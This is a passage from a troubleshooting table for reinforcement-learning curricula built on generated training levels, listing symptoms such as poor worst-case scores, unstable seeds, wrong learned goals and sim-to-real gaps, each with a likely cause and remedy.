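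| The method with the best score on random levels does poorly on structured ones | Training consists mostly of mild mixtures of features | Add levels where one feature is strong, or use a ladder that raises the difficulty |
| The average improves but the worst quarter does not | One feature causes most of the failures | Test each feature separately, then train more on the one that limits the student |
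| The worst quarter looks terrible until new episodes are run | The ranking picked out unlucky levels | Score on fresh episodes and make more attempts per level |
| The student fails at the easiest version of the task | It never learned the basics, or lost them later | Start with easy levels and keep some in the mix throughout |
| One or two seeds fail completely | Training is unstable | Report each seed, then try an easier start or a steadier method |
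| Scores are still rising when training ends | The budget is too small to rank the methods | Extend the runs of the best two or three |
| The generator wins at equal numbers of updates but loses at equal steps | Scoring levels uses up too much of the budget | Score fewer levels, or score them less often |
| The student is skilful but goes for the wrong thing | It has learned the wrong goal | Add levels where the intended goal and the apparent one lead to different actions |
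| Success is high on every generated test but low on recorded real cases | The level space lacks a feature that matters | Sort the failures by kind and add what is missing |
| Every policy does much worse on the physical robot than in simulation | The simulator gets the physics or the sensors wrong | Correct the simulator before comparing ways of choosing levels |
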